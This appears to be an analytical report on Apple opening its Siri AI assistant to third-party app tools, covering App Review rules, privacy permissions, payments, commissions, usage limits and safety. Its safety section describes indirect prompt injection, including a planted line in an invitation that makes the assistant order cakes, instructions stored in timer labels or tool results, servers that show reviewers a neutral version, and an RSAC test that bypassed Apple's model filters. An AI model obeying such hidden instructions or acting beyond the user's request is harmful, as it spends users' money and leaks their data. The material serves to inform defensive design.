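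Changing the skill file should require a new review, because the file is part of the signed app and the company can change it only by submitting an update. This would no longer hold if Apple let apps download skills separately, so Apple's terms need to address that possibility.

The company can still influence Siri AI from its own servers without changing the file. The results of "find tables" could include the sentence "Recommend the tasting menu before booking." Siri AI might treat this sentence as an instruction, and the company could change it every day.

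Rule 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading or running code that introduces or changes features. A language model can act on an English sentence much as a computer runs code, though the sentence is not code in the usual sense. Apple has not said whether the rule covers such text. Rule 2.5.19 may be a stronger basis for enforcement, because Apple's summary concerns what the app does after approval, however the developer changes that behavior.

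Developers faced a similar problem before Siri AI. In the forum thread *Section 2.3.1 of the App Store Review Guidelines and Feature Flags*, a developer asked how the hidden-features rule applied to remote switches that turn parts of an app on or off. Rejection Decoder's *Guideline 2.5.2 Rejection* advises developers to remove any switch for an unreviewed feature and explain to App Review what their other remote settings control. The site had logged no public cases under this rule, so its advice is weak evidence of how Apple applies it.

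On that advice, the restaurant company could update opening hours and menus from its servers as ordinary content. It should not submit the app with an unfinished "move booking" tool that is missing from the review notes and then switch the tool on after approval.

### Permission to share personal data

In November 2025 Apple changed rule 5.1.2 to require developers to disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* describes that month's changes as part of a broader trend towards stricter privacy practices.

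The restaurant app has to pass a customer's name and phone number, and perhaps a guest's allergy, to the restaurant. The company might also use an outside AI service to interpret a request such as "somewhere quiet, and one of us is vegan". It needs permission before it sends personal data to that service, even if the customer made the request through Siri AI.

A tool that runs in the background may have no screen on which to ask for permission. The company could get permission when the customer sets up the app, or have the tool show a request in Siri before it sends anything. The company should not assume that a customer who asks Siri AI for a table has agreed to share data with another AI company.

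The rule does not address whether developers must ask permission for what Siri AI sends to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple probably does not expect every developer to do so, since the customer chose to use Siri AI and Apple runs the servers.

It also doesn't cover data that moves between apps. If a customer asks Siri AI to text the booking details to a friend, neither developer has sent anything to the other. The customer asked for the transfer, but may not know which details it will include.

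### Physical and digital purchases

Apple's payment rules depend mainly on what the customer is buying. For physical goods, and for services used outside the app, developers must use a payment method such as Apple Pay or a card instead of Apple's In-App Purchase system. For digital features and subscriptions, they generally have to offer In-App Purchase, with exceptions that vary by country and type of app.

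A deposit for Saturday's dinner is therefore outside In-App Purchase, because the customer eats the meal at the restaurant. A monthly plan that gives early notice of free tables is a digital feature and would normally need In-App Purchase. If the company offered tools for both, "pay deposit" could charge a saved card, but "join the monthly plan" normally could not.

These rules determine the payment method but not how the customer approves the charge. The company doesn't know whether Siri AI can show the In-App Purchase screen during a conversation, or whether a spoken "yes" will be enough to approve a card payment. The terms Apple hasn't published may also cover commission on orders placed through Siri AI.

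Industry-specific rules also apply to Siri AI actions, and some will be awkward to follow in a conversation. Open Terms Archive reports that loan apps must disclose all loan terms and cannot charge an annual rate above 36%. A tool that let a user accept a loan with one spoken sentence would have to present those terms first.

### What review can establish about a language model's choices

App Review can check a tool's code much more reliably than it can check when Siri AI will use the tool.

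| Question about the restaurant app | Can a reviewer answer it before release? |
|---|---|
| What happens when Siri AI calls "cancel booking"? | Yes, for the submitted build and the servers as they are that day |
| Do the descriptions and the skill match the tools? | Yes, by reading them and trying the tools |
| Does the app always ask before it cancels? | Yes, if its code requires confirmation; no, if only the skill asks for it |
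| How often does Siri AI choose the right tool? | Only as an estimate, from many test requests |
| Will it choose correctly on a customer's phone? | Only partly, because the customer's apps, data and wording will differ |
| Will it make the same choices next month? | No, because Apple can update Siri AI and the company can change its servers |

A few successful tests prove little, whether App Store reviewers or developers run them. If Siri AI cancelled the wrong booking in one request out of 50, a reviewer who made ten independent requests would have only an 18% chance of seeing the mistake. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, a tester would need about 300 requests without a failure.

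The guidelines set no acceptable failure rate. They require developers to test for bugs and take responsibility for everything in their apps, including outside software such as advertising and analytics services. But Siri AI is Apple's software, not part of the app. If "cancel booking" works correctly but Siri AI calls it at the wrong time, the existing rules do not settle whether the restaurant company has submitted a faulty app.

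A reviewer can still judge how much damage a mistaken call could do. "Find tables" is harmless if Siri AI uses it by accident, but "cancel booking" could lose the customer a table. If the app's code requires confirmation before every cancellation, the reviewer can verify that safeguard without estimating how often Siri AI makes mistakes.

Review before release is weaker still against a developer who intends to deceive. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many posed as ordinary services, such as language lessons, but under certain conditions opened a tool for making explicit AI images. A server controlled which version appeared when someone installed one of these apps. The network appears to have been publishing them for about a year.

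Tsai concludes that App Review can police this kind of deception only after it happens. The case supports him on apps whose servers can tell users apart, though it doesn't show how many such apps Apple stopped. Apple says it terminated more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse last year. A dishonest restaurant company could use the same method with Siri AI, returning neutral results to the reviewer and promotional instructions to customers.

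Apple may also find it hard to monitor custom actions after release. Apple says it designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own staff cannot read users' requests. Unless users choose to share more, Apple may have to rely on their complaints and on repeated tests of released apps.

Developers need to know exactly what went wrong. Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of App Review whom Tsai also quotes, says he deliberately kept the guidelines vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He argues that this works only if reviewers tell developers what they saw. In one recent case he describes, Apple's termination notice didn't identify an app, build or date, or include a screenshot.

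That detail would matter more with Siri AI, because a request that fails once may work the next time. To investigate a rejection, the restaurant company would need the reviewer's exact words, the operating system version and what was on the screen. It would also need to know which other apps were installed, since Siri AI may have chosen one of them instead.

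## Mistaken and manipulated actions: the safety case for review

App Review can check what happens when Siri AI calls "cancel booking", but something Siri AI reads in a different app may still lead it to cancel a customer's table. Siri AI can also take an old address from an email and pass it to a food-ordering app, and the customer may never look at the email or the app.

In an example from Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri helped plan a party around a match. It found the schedule online, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the menu, and prepared to send it to a group chat. A single request drew on the web and private messages and ended with something other people would read. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) said in *How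 to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* that Siri's greater power comes "at the cost of deeper access".

### Four kinds of failure

Siri AI may choose the wrong action. Suppose a customer of the food-ordering app also has a weekly meal plan. They say "cancel dinner", meaning tonight's order, and Siri AI cancels the plan. The app's code worked correctly, so the developer sees no error.

Siri AI may also choose the right action but misread the request. The customer asks for last Friday's curry "at home", and Siri AI takes the address from a contact card that still lists their old flat. Apple shows developers how an app can ask for a missing detail, using the example of a timer app that requests a name when another timer is already running. Here, the app has no reason to ask for an address because Siri AI has supplied one.

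Another person can cause a failure deliberately. A neighbour's invitation to a street party might include a line telling AI assistants to order a dozen cakes from a particular bakery. The user asks Siri AI only to put the party in the calendar, but it reads the whole invitation and also orders the cakes. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction comes from content the model reads rather than from the user.

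Finally, Siri AI may do what the user wants but pass on too much private information. If the user asks it to tell a friend when the curry will arrive, it might copy the delivery notes into the message, including the front door code.

Tests with ordinary requests can catch mistakes, but they reveal much less about prompt injection, because an attacker can keep changing the wording until one version works.

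### How hidden instructions cause harm

A language model receives the user's request and the content it needs as text, and it cannot always tell instructions from information. *Secure your app* (2026), a session at Apple's June developer conference, describes two ways an attacker could exploit this. The attacker may change the details of an action the user asked for, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to someone else, or may cause a different action, such as opening a web page when the user only wanted a summary of an email.

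The engineers cited Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", a rule of thumb that an AI system is most dangerous when it has access to private data, reads content from untrusted sources, and can communicate with the outside world. Apple widened the last condition to include any action with side effects. Siri AI can meet all three when it reads a user's mail and calls tools in other apps.

Some actions that look harmless also carry a risk. A tool that starts a kitchen timer might let the model write the timer's label. If an attacker's text ends up in that label, Siri AI could read it again days later when the user asks for a list of timers. The restaurant-booking app would have the same weakness if its tools could save notes on a booking.

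Apple's engineers called preventing indirect prompt injection "an active research area". They advised developers to work out how exposed their apps are and to limit the damage an attack could do.

### Apple's advice to developers

That work begins with threat modelling, in which a developer lists what an attacker could reach and what harm could follow. Apple's engineers demonstrated it on Loose Leaf, an imaginary social network for tea drinkers with an AI feature that plans tea parties. They first marked the content that outsiders could write, which included friends' posts and calendar events, since anyone can send an invitation. They then considered what each action could do.

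| Action in Loose Leaf | Risk |
|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money |
| Post to a public feed | Private information becomes public |
| Start a brewing timer | The label stores instructions for a later request |
| Delete a photo | The user loses data, especially if the app has no undo |

The food-ordering company could do the same. It should treat the dish names and descriptions in its customers' order histories as untrusted because restaurants wrote them, even though the app holds the histories itself.

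The engineers recommended starting with deterministic safeguards, which work the same way every time, such as requiring confirmation before the code runs. Probabilistic safeguards, such as spotlighting, only reduce the risk. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, but an attacker may be able to word an instruction so that the model follows it anyway. In Apple's *「プライバシーとセキュリティ」グループラボ* (2026), a question session on privacy and security, an Apple engineer said that Siri AI combines confirmation prompts with spotlighting.

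#### Confirmation

When Siri AI chooses an intent, the operating system estimates the risk before the app's code runs. It bases this estimate on the action's known side effects, such as deleting something, and the current state of the system. If the risk is high, the system doesn't start the intent unless the user approves the action.

The system can also ask for confirmation when an action could affect other people. Apple's *OwnershipProvidingEntity* documentation gives the example of a photo album shared with family or made public. The developer labels the album as shared or public, and the system prompts the user when an intent acts on it. The prompt explains the context, so the user knows that deleting the album affects others.

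An app can add its own confirmation prompt whether or not the system shows one. Developers can configure these checks for particular situations, according to an answer in the forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*.

#### Authentication

People can use Siri without unlocking their phone, so anyone who picks up a locked phone might be able to reach an app's actions. Developers can prevent this by requiring the user to unlock the device before a custom intent runs. For an intent with a schema, Apple sets a minimum requirement based on how sensitive the task is. Developers can make it stricter, but the app won't build in Xcode if they weaken it.

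Authentication doesn't replace confirmation. Unlocking the phone shows that the owner is probably present, but not that the owner wants to order a dozen cakes.

### Custom actions have no schema to inherit from

Apple gave this advice in June, before it opened Siri AI to custom actions. An intent that adopts the schema for deleting photos automatically receives Apple's risk information for that task. "Reorder" has no schema. Apple's engineers said that all intents have risk information, but explained only how schemas supply it. Apple's June guidance leaves unclear whether the system treats custom actions as risky by default or uses something the developer declares.

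In the forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked Apple, among other things, whether an intent could declare its own risk level, whether users could see a record of what Siri AI had done, and what happens when a multi-step task fails halfway. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested asking elsewhere.

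Apple had earlier presented the fixed list as a safety feature. At another June question session, someone asked why Apple did not use skills written in Markdown, as other AI companies did. According to Apple's summary (2026), fixed schemas let the system guarantee a predictable and safe experience, which an open system of skills would make harder. Five months later, Apple opened a preview of Markdown skills. It may have developed new protections by then, or decided that the flexibility was worth some extra risk.

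On the day the preview opened, AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) reported remarks by John Ternus, Apple's chief executive. He said Apple wanted Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it could be sure that users understood the risks. This fits a cautious release but doesn't explain why submissions have to wait until spring.

Until Apple explains how the system rates custom tools, developers would be wise to assume it will not ask for confirmation. The food-ordering company should put a confirmation in the code of "reorder" and require an unlocked phone. Writing "always ask before ordering" in a skill is not enough, because a skill only guides the model.

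### What one test of Apple's safeguards found

Researchers at RSAC, the organization behind the RSA security conference, tested an earlier Apple system in 2025. They targeted the on-device language model, which other companies' apps can use. According to 9to5Mac, they combined two attack strategies to get past Apple's restrictions and make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Milan (2026) reports a 76% success rate in *Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*.

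RSAC reported the problem to Apple on 15 October 2025. It estimated from the number of App Store reviews that between 100,000 and more than a million people already used apps that could expose the weakness. This rough estimate does not mean that anyone attacked them. By April 2026 Apple had corrected the issue and strengthened its safeguards.

The 76% figure is not an estimate for Siri AI, because the two systems differ in several ways:

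- The researchers attacked a model on the device, while custom Siri AI actions use Private Cloud Compute.
- In the RSAC case an app sends text to the model. With Siri AI, the model reads content from several apps and then calls their tools.
- The attack defeated filters on what goes into and comes out of the model. Siri AI also has confirmations, which can stop an action after the model has made a bad choice.

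The test still shows that keeping the details of Apple's filtering secret gave users limited protection, because the researchers succeeded about three times in four without knowing exactly how it worked. Apple gave no figures in its June session on how often spotlighting or confirmations stop an attack, so it is hard to say how much safer Siri AI is.

Neither the RSAC result nor David Pogue's log shows how often Siri AI makes honest mistakes when it acts in other companies' apps. For custom actions, AI Strides says the "decisive test" is whether Siri selects and coordinates them reliably once customers can use them.

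There is little evidence about how often the model fails, so developers should prefer safeguards that still work when it does. For example, a confirmation step built into an app's "reorder" action protects the customer whether Siri AI misheard the request or followed an instruction hidden in a restaurant's menu.

### Confirmations that people read

An assistant that asks for confirmation before every action saves little time, and people who see constant prompts may learn to approve them without reading them.

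If someone makes 20 requests a day and has to approve every one, they would see 600 prompts in 30 days. Suppose Siri AI made a mistake in one request out of 200. Only three of those prompts would need a "no", and few people would read all 600 carefully enough to catch them. If Siri AI required approval for only the two riskiest requests each day, the user would see 60 prompts over the same period and could give each one more attention.

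The objection therefore justifies skipping some confirmations, but not letting Siri AI spend money without asking. Apple's system follows this logic by requesting confirmation mainly for risky actions. Developers have also been able to make confirmation requests conditional since June 2024, according to Apple's log of framework changes. The food-ordering app could request confirmation whenever the address differs from the one on the original order, which would catch the curry order being sent to the old flat.

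The wording of prompts matters as much as their number. "Send one curry to 14 Mill Lane for £18?" would reveal a wrong address even to someone half paying attention, while "Place this order?" would not.

Another approach is to ask the user once to approve a whole task. In iOS 27, Apple's Passwords app can visit websites and replace weak passwords after a single tap. 9to5Mac reports that the app first asks for temporary access to the verification codes in the user's messages or email. This works well for a narrow task that Apple designed itself. A similar permission for "anything in the food-ordering app" would be much riskier, because the user could not know what they were agreeing to.

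For minor, reversible actions, an undo option is usually better than a confirmation prompt. If Siri AI adds the wrong dish to a basket, the customer can remove it. Undo helps much less with a message containing a door code, because the recipient may already have read it.

### Who should provide each safeguard

Apple, app developers and App Review can each deal with different parts of the four failures. A sensible division would be as follows.

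| Failure | Operating system | App | App Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Ask when two tools fit the request | Describe tools clearly and offer undo | Check that descriptions match the code |
| Misread request | Ask about unclear people or places | Show the address, date and price before acting | Check that costly actions show these details |
| Hidden instructions | Mark untrusted content and ask more often after reading it | Require confirmation and an unlocked device | Check that risky tools have both safeguards |
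| Too much private data | Pass on only what the request needs | Leave unnecessary details out of entities | Question sensitive data that the feature does not need |

The operating system has to handle any safety check that depends on the whole request. If Siri AI orders a dozen cakes because of a neighbour's invitation, the bakery's app receives only the order. Siri AI has read the invitation, so Apple's software can apply stricter checks.

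Apple also controls how data moves between apps. In June its engineers said that Apple routes actions through the system partly for privacy, and that Siri sends another company's app only what the request calls for. This should reduce accidental sharing, but it still depends on Siri AI correctly identifying what the request requires. A developer can make the door code safer by leaving it out of the order entity, so Siri AI never receives it from the app.

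Users can also exclude individual apps from Siri AI through a setting added in iOS 27.2, as Klosowski (2026) reported in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had asked for this option because AI features might send content from secure messaging apps off the device without the user's knowledge. Someone could exclude a private messaging app and still order food by voice. The setting protects only people who know about it, so it cannot replace safe defaults.

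The app's developer knows the consequences of each action and whether anyone can reverse it. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) advises companies to list their intents, review the confirmation and authentication requirements, and test complete AI workflows. NowSecure sells security testing for mobile apps, so it benefits if companies take the threat seriously, but its advice agrees with Apple's own. Developers should also plan for interruptions. Since June, Apple has let an intent distinguish a user's cancellation from a timeout. If a booking change stops halfway, the restaurant app can use this to decide whether to restore the original booking or finish the change.

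An app reviewer can check in a few minutes whether a "reorder" action runs on a locked phone and whether it charges a card without asking. App Review is poorly placed to find every hidden instruction that could mislead Siri AI, because attackers write those instructions in emails, invitations and reviews, often long after Apple has approved the app.

Apple could avoid even this work by having the system require confirmation before every custom action. That would protect people without any review, but the prompts would be so frequent that users would stop reading them. To prompt less often, the system needs information about which actions are harmless. OpenAI gets this information by requiring developers to label their actions, and Apple could do the same.

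A false label would then remove a safeguard. If the food-ordering company marked "join weekly plan" as an action that only reads information, Siri AI might sign customers up without asking. A reviewer who tried the tool would see the charge and could reject the app before anyone paid for a plan they didn't want.

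## Fees, usage limits and choice between apps: what the missing terms must settle

A month after opening the preview, Apple had apparently still not published the terms and usage policies it promised. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) reported on 4 November that Apple had yet to detail them, and it seems not to have done so since. Apple's usage terms for Apple Intelligence cover Siri AI, but they apply to the people who use the assistant, not to the developers whose apps it calls.

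Apple could publish the developer terms with little warning. It updated its licence agreement and review guidelines on 8 June 2026, the day its developer conference opened, and AppleMagazine (2026) wrote that Apple often times such changes this way. Companies' lawyers would like to see the terms sooner. In *Are there specific developer integration terms or agreements for Siri*, a developer asks on behalf of a legal team about an app that would let employees check their schedules and request time off through Siri.

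### Who has raised which questions

Rijo, who founded the marketing news site PPC Land, asked on 4 November what terms Apple would set before submissions open. He also noted that there are no figures on how many requests reach other companies' apps.

Developers were already worried about fees before Apple announced Siri AI in June. 9to5Mac's *Apple wants apps to integrate with Siri in iOS 27* relays a May 2026 report by the technology news site The Information that some Chinese developers were hesitating because they feared Apple would charge them. Gadget Hacks, also writing before the announcement, suggested that a "Siri tax" might take the form of tiered access instead of an openly announced commission.

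Two further questions, inferred from how the preview works, are whether an action in another company's app counts against the customer's daily allowance and how Siri AI should choose when two installed apps can do the same job.

### Usage: whose allowance covers an action

Private Cloud Compute handles every request that calls a custom tool, so each curry order placed through Siri AI uses Apple's computing time. Apple also pays for the models. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) cited an earlier report that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether the payment rises with use.

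Apple could cover or limit the cost of custom actions in three main ways.

| Option | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Count each action against the customer's daily allowance | Apple, which limits its costs and can sell extra access | Customers who use Siri AI heavily, and the apps they want to use once the allowance has run out |
| Exempt actions in other companies' apps | Customers and developers | Apple, which pays for the processing |
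| Charge developers, perhaps above a free quota | Customers, and companies that earn enough on each order to pay | Free apps and small developers |

The first option looks most likely. Apple's list of limited features, reproduced by MacRumors, includes Siri AI, so a request to reorder the curry would count toward the limits unless Apple made an exception. The list also includes some of the processing that other companies' apps cause.

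Customers would also need to know how much of the allowance each request uses. The limits may vary with complexity, so rescheduling Saturday's dinner could use more than asking when it starts. If Apple counts individual calls, an app whose tools handle one item at a time would use up its customers' allowances faster.

When a customer reaches a limit, the feature becomes temporarily unavailable, according to iClarified. The customer can still open the food-ordering app and reorder by hand. An App Shortcut's set phrase might also keep working if the phone can handle it without Apple's servers, though Apple has not confirmed this. Until it does, the food-ordering company has some reason to keep the shortcut even after it can release the tool.

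A limit that interrupts a task could do more harm. Suppose Siri AI books the new table for Saturday, but the customer's allowance runs out before Siri AI can cancel the old one. The customer now has two bookings and may be charged for missing one. Apple could prevent this by letting Siri AI finish any request it has started. A single "move booking" tool would also avoid the problem, because the app's own code would finish the change.

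#### Could Apple charge developers for usage?

Gadget Hacks listed three signs to watch for: tiered access to the programming interface, usage quotas in developer agreements, and silence on commercial terms. Only the silence has appeared so far, and it is weak evidence because Apple has not published the rest of the terms either.

Apple's plan to sell customers extra access is better evidence. Apple already ties other AI features to its storage plans. According to its support page, customers can get features such as video summaries for one home camera with the 2 TB plan, two with 6 TB and five with 12 TB. More Siri AI use on the larger plans would follow the same pattern, and Apple would not have to bill developers.

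Apple's usage terms for customers also allow it to restrict excessive or automated use, according to iClarified. The developer terms will need a similar rule for apps, because a skill that makes Siri AI repeat needless searches could waste both Apple's computing time and the customer's allowance.

### Money: commission on what Siri AI sells

Under Apple's existing rules, the curry is not sold through In-App Purchase, but a digital subscription normally is, and Apple takes a commission on it. Selling either through Siri AI would not by itself change this. It is unclear whether Apple will add a charge for Siri AI's help and whether that charge could apply to the curry.

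The Information reported that Apple told some developers it would not charge a commission in the early stages of the partnership but had not ruled out introducing one later. Apple was courting Chinese companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The talks were private and took place before Apple had announced Siri AI or opened it to custom actions. They suggest that Apple will charge no commission at first, but they don't commit Apple to those terms for the food-ordering company.

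9to5Mac found it hard to see how a fee could apply if the integration involved only App Intents. Collecting a percentage of physical sales would be difficult. Apple processes In-App Purchases and knows what each customer paid, but a food-ordering app does not have to send Siri AI the price of an order. Apple would have to rely on the developer's sales reports and perhaps audit them. A fixed charge per request would avoid that problem, but it would be the same for a £60 dinner order and a free change of delivery address.

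#### What Epic v. Apple leaves open

In the United States an app can also send customers to the developer's website to pay for digital purchases. Apple and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, are still fighting over what Apple may charge for this.

MacRumors' *Epic Games Wins Reversal of Stay in App Store Fee Legal Battle* (2026) traces the dispute to a trial that Apple largely won, though Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered the company in 2021 to relax its rules against directing customers to other ways of paying. Apple then imposed a 27% fee on purchases made that way, and she held it in contempt. On 11 December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt ruling but told her to reconsider what Apple could charge, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025).

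The law firm Perkins Coie stresses that under that decision Apple may recover only the costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" for coordinating external links. MacRumors' *Apple Wins Ability to Charge Fees on External Payment Links* (2025) reports that the court also recommended "some compensation" for Apple's intellectual property. Passing a customer to a website may cost very little, so the compensation for intellectual property could make up most of the fee. Apple cannot collect anything until the district court approves a rate.

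iClarified's *Apple Seeks Court Approval for 15% Commission on External App Purchases* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Apple proposed a commission of 15% on linked purchases from standard apps, and 10% or 5% for apps in qualifying programmes. If a customer followed a link from an app and bought a $10 monthly plan on a restaurant company's website, the commission would be $1.50 at the standard rate, and $1.00 or $0.50 at the reduced rates.

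| Basis for the fee | Apple's share of $10 |
|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | $0 |
| August proposal, qualifying programmes | $0.50 or $1.00 |
| August proposal, standard apps | $1.50 |
| Apple's earlier 27% fee | $2.70 |

Mendes (2026), in *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*, noted that Apple filed the proposal just as the Supreme Court refused to pause the lower court's work on the rate. The lower court is still working on it and has ordered Apple to hand over a sample of 3,200 documents it had withheld. The deadline is 8 December, according to Levytam (2026) in *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*.

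The Supreme Court will not set a rate. The docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) shows that the justices agreed on 30 June to hear only one of Apple's questions, with argument on 11 January 2027. The law firm FKKS (2026) says the issue is whether violating the "spirit" of an injunction is enough for contempt, and expects a decision in 2027. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) warns that links could stop being free that year.

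#### How the case could affect Siri AI

If a customer says "join the monthly plan" and Siri AI opens the company's sign-up page, the purchase looks much like one that starts with a tap on a link. The same limits on fees would presumably apply, though none of these rulings mentions voice assistants. Apple could forbid developers to use Siri AI for such links, but that would probably start a new argument about the 2021 order. A charge on the curry is a separate matter, because the dispute concerns purchases that would otherwise go through In-App Purchase.

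Apple has a reason to say little about commission for now, because the submission window could open before the Supreme Court decides and before the district court approves a rate. Apple's simplest course would be to leave its payment rules as they are and reserve the right to charge for Siri AI later, as OpenAI has done for apps in ChatGPT. Developers would pay nothing extra at first, but a company that came to depend on orders through Siri AI would have little bargaining power if Apple then introduced a fee.

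A permanent waiver would remove that risk and might persuade hesitant companies to join, but Apple would give up future revenue. An immediate fee would bring in money sooner but confirm the fears that Chinese developers reportedly expressed in May. A free start with no long-term promise fits the reported talks best of the three options.

### Choice: which app gets the request

Siri AI considers a custom tool mainly when the customer names the app or is already using it, which avoids many conflicts between competing apps. But if a customer has deliveries on the way from two food apps, "add a drink to my order" could refer to either order. Conflicts are more common for tasks with a schema, such as sending a message, which every messaging app can do.

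Apple's software chooses between apps. PPC Land reported that Apple has described a "system orchestrator", which coordinates Siri AI's abilities using the Spotlight index and an on-device toolbox of app actions. Developers can improve their descriptions, but Apple has not told them how the software would choose between two equally suitable apps.

| Basis for the choice | Who gains | Who loses | Evidence so far |
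|---|---|---|---|
| A default the customer sets | Apps with loyal customers | Apps that few people select as their default | Apple's engineers described no such setting for custom tools |
| Past use | Apps people already use | New apps | Siri AI already does this for tasks with a schema |
| Asking the customer | Smaller apps that appear beside a popular rival | Customers, who have to answer another question | An app can already offer a list of options within its own action |
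| Payment by developers | Apple and companies with large advertising budgets | Customers and smaller rivals | No sign of it in the preview |

Past use is the most likely basis for choosing between apps' custom tools because Apple already relies on it elsewhere. But if Siri AI sends a request to the app that handled the last one, it adds to that app's history and makes the same choice more likely next time. A small early lead could grow even if a newer app is better.

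Choosing apps by past use could help Apple's own apps even without a rule that favors them. Reminders comes with the iPhone, so a customer may have used it for five years before installing a rival to-do app. When that customer says "remind me to call Anna", the history favors Reminders. Naming the new app each time would solve the problem, but few people would keep doing it. With a default setting, the customer would have to choose only once, and Apple could also address the suspicion that it steers requests to its own apps.

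Paid placement would matter most when no installed app suits the request. Someone who asks for "a table for two tonight" has not chosen a restaurant app, and companies would pay to be the one Siri AI suggests. Apple already sells advertising in App Store search, so it could sell these suggestions too. But it forbids developers to advertise before answering a Siri request, and customers might object if Apple took money for something it does not allow others to do. Apple would find it even harder to defend taking payment to favor one of two apps a customer already has, since Siri AI might spend the customer's money in the wrong one.

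Whichever method Apple uses to choose between apps, the terms will have to stop developers from manipulating it with false activity reports or exaggerated tool descriptions. A ban on exaggerated descriptions, like OpenAI's, would help honest developers, who would otherwise have to exaggerate too or lose requests.

### Information: what developers will learn

A developer's own code runs whenever Siri AI calls a tool, so the food-ordering company can count the orders it receives but not the requests that never reached its app. If Siri AI places 1,000 orders with the company in a month, customers may have asked 1,100 times (a 91% success rate) or 5,000 times (20%). The company's records would look the same either way.

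The requests may be missing because Siri AI misinterpreted the customer's request, chose another app or reached a usage limit. The company could fix a poor description if it knew that was the problem, but it can do nothing about a limit.

Apple has not said what it will report, and its record with web publishers is not encouraging. When Siri AI came out in September, Rijo pointed out that Apple didn't tell sites how often their content appeared in answers or what questions people asked, and offered no dashboard of citations. Microsoft gives websites citation reports. Google extended its AI performance reports to every site on 31 August 2026, though without data on clicks or queries.

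Apple could give app developers one of three levels of detail.

- **No reports.** Developers would have only their own records. Large companies could partly make up for this with customer surveys, which small ones can rarely afford.
- **Totals.** Apple could report how often Siri AI called each tool, how often a call failed and perhaps how often another app got a similar request. Developers could find faults without seeing what any one person said.
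- **Actual requests.** Developers would learn most from customers' own words, but those words may include addresses, health details or the names of friends.

Apple is unlikely to provide the third, because it designed Private Cloud Compute so that its staff cannot read requests. It is more likely to provide totals, since App Store Connect already gives developers combined figures on downloads and app use. Google's reports also give partial information. Apple might still leave out the number of requests an app lost, because in a market with only two food apps, that figure would reveal how well the other one was doing.

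#### Advertisers

Customers who order through Siri AI can skip the screens where an app shows ads. If a restaurant pays for a banner at the top of a food-ordering app, a customer who asks Siri AI for their usual curry may never see it. The app company gains if it earns a share of each order but loses if it depends on selling banners.

Companies that advertise their own Siri AI features would also have trouble measuring the results. If the food-ordering company ran a campaign telling people to reorder by asking Siri, and orders rose by 5%, it could not tell whether few people had tried the feature or many had tried it unsuccessfully without a count of failed requests. Totals from Apple would be enough to answer that.

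#### Publishers

Publishers have more to lose, because Siri AI can answer a question from web sources without the user opening a page. Apple's examples include football scores, holiday tips and nearby coffee shops, which Rijo describes as commercial queries that used to produce a click. He also cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, reduced clicks to other sites. The experiment did not test Siri AI, but Siri AI's answers could have a similar effect.

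Apple lets publishers decide separately whether it can crawl their pages, train models on them and retrieve them for live answers. But publishers cannot measure what they would gain or lose by withdrawing their content.

The terms for custom actions may not help with this, since they concern apps, not websites. A newspaper with an app could add its articles to the Spotlight index and offer a tool such as "play today's briefing". It would then know how often people used the briefing, even if it had no data on the answers Siri AI drew from its website. Reports covering both would show whether the app was regaining readers the website had lost.

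### Strict terms or mild ones

Apple made a strong case for strict terms in June, when it objected to giving rival assistants broad powers over apps without extra protections. Custom actions give Siri AI more of those powers. If Apple let any developer's tool charge a card without confirmation, the European Commission could fairly ask why rival assistants needed tighter controls.

Strict rules could also help developers as a group, because a careful developer cannot prevent the damage from other developers' mistakes alone. Customers who get one unwanted delivery may stop ordering through Siri AI, even from companies whose tools work well.

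The case for mild terms is that Apple needs popular apps to take part. The Star's *Key app developers have yet to embrace Apple's new Siri AI* (2026) reported just before the September release that the system would need plenty of support from app makers. A large company can wait, because its customers will keep opening its app by hand. Some of these companies also oppose Apple in court. Microsoft, whose Outlook app is on Apple's list of planned integrations, backed Epic at the Supreme Court alongside Spotify, 32 states and the District of Columbia, according to *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026).

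Small developers have less choice than large companies. TWiT, summarising a podcast discussion, suggested that apps without App Intents support could become less relevant than better-connected competitors. To avoid that, small developers may accept terms that a large company would refuse. If Apple's terms were very demanding, customers could end up with many small apps in Siri AI but few of the ones they use most.

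However, Apple has more room to demand safety measures, such as payment confirmations, honest descriptions and accurate activity reports, than to demand a commission. Adding a confirmation before payment takes a developer a little work once, while a commission reduces the income from every sale. The reported reluctance among Chinese developers was about fees, not safety rules.
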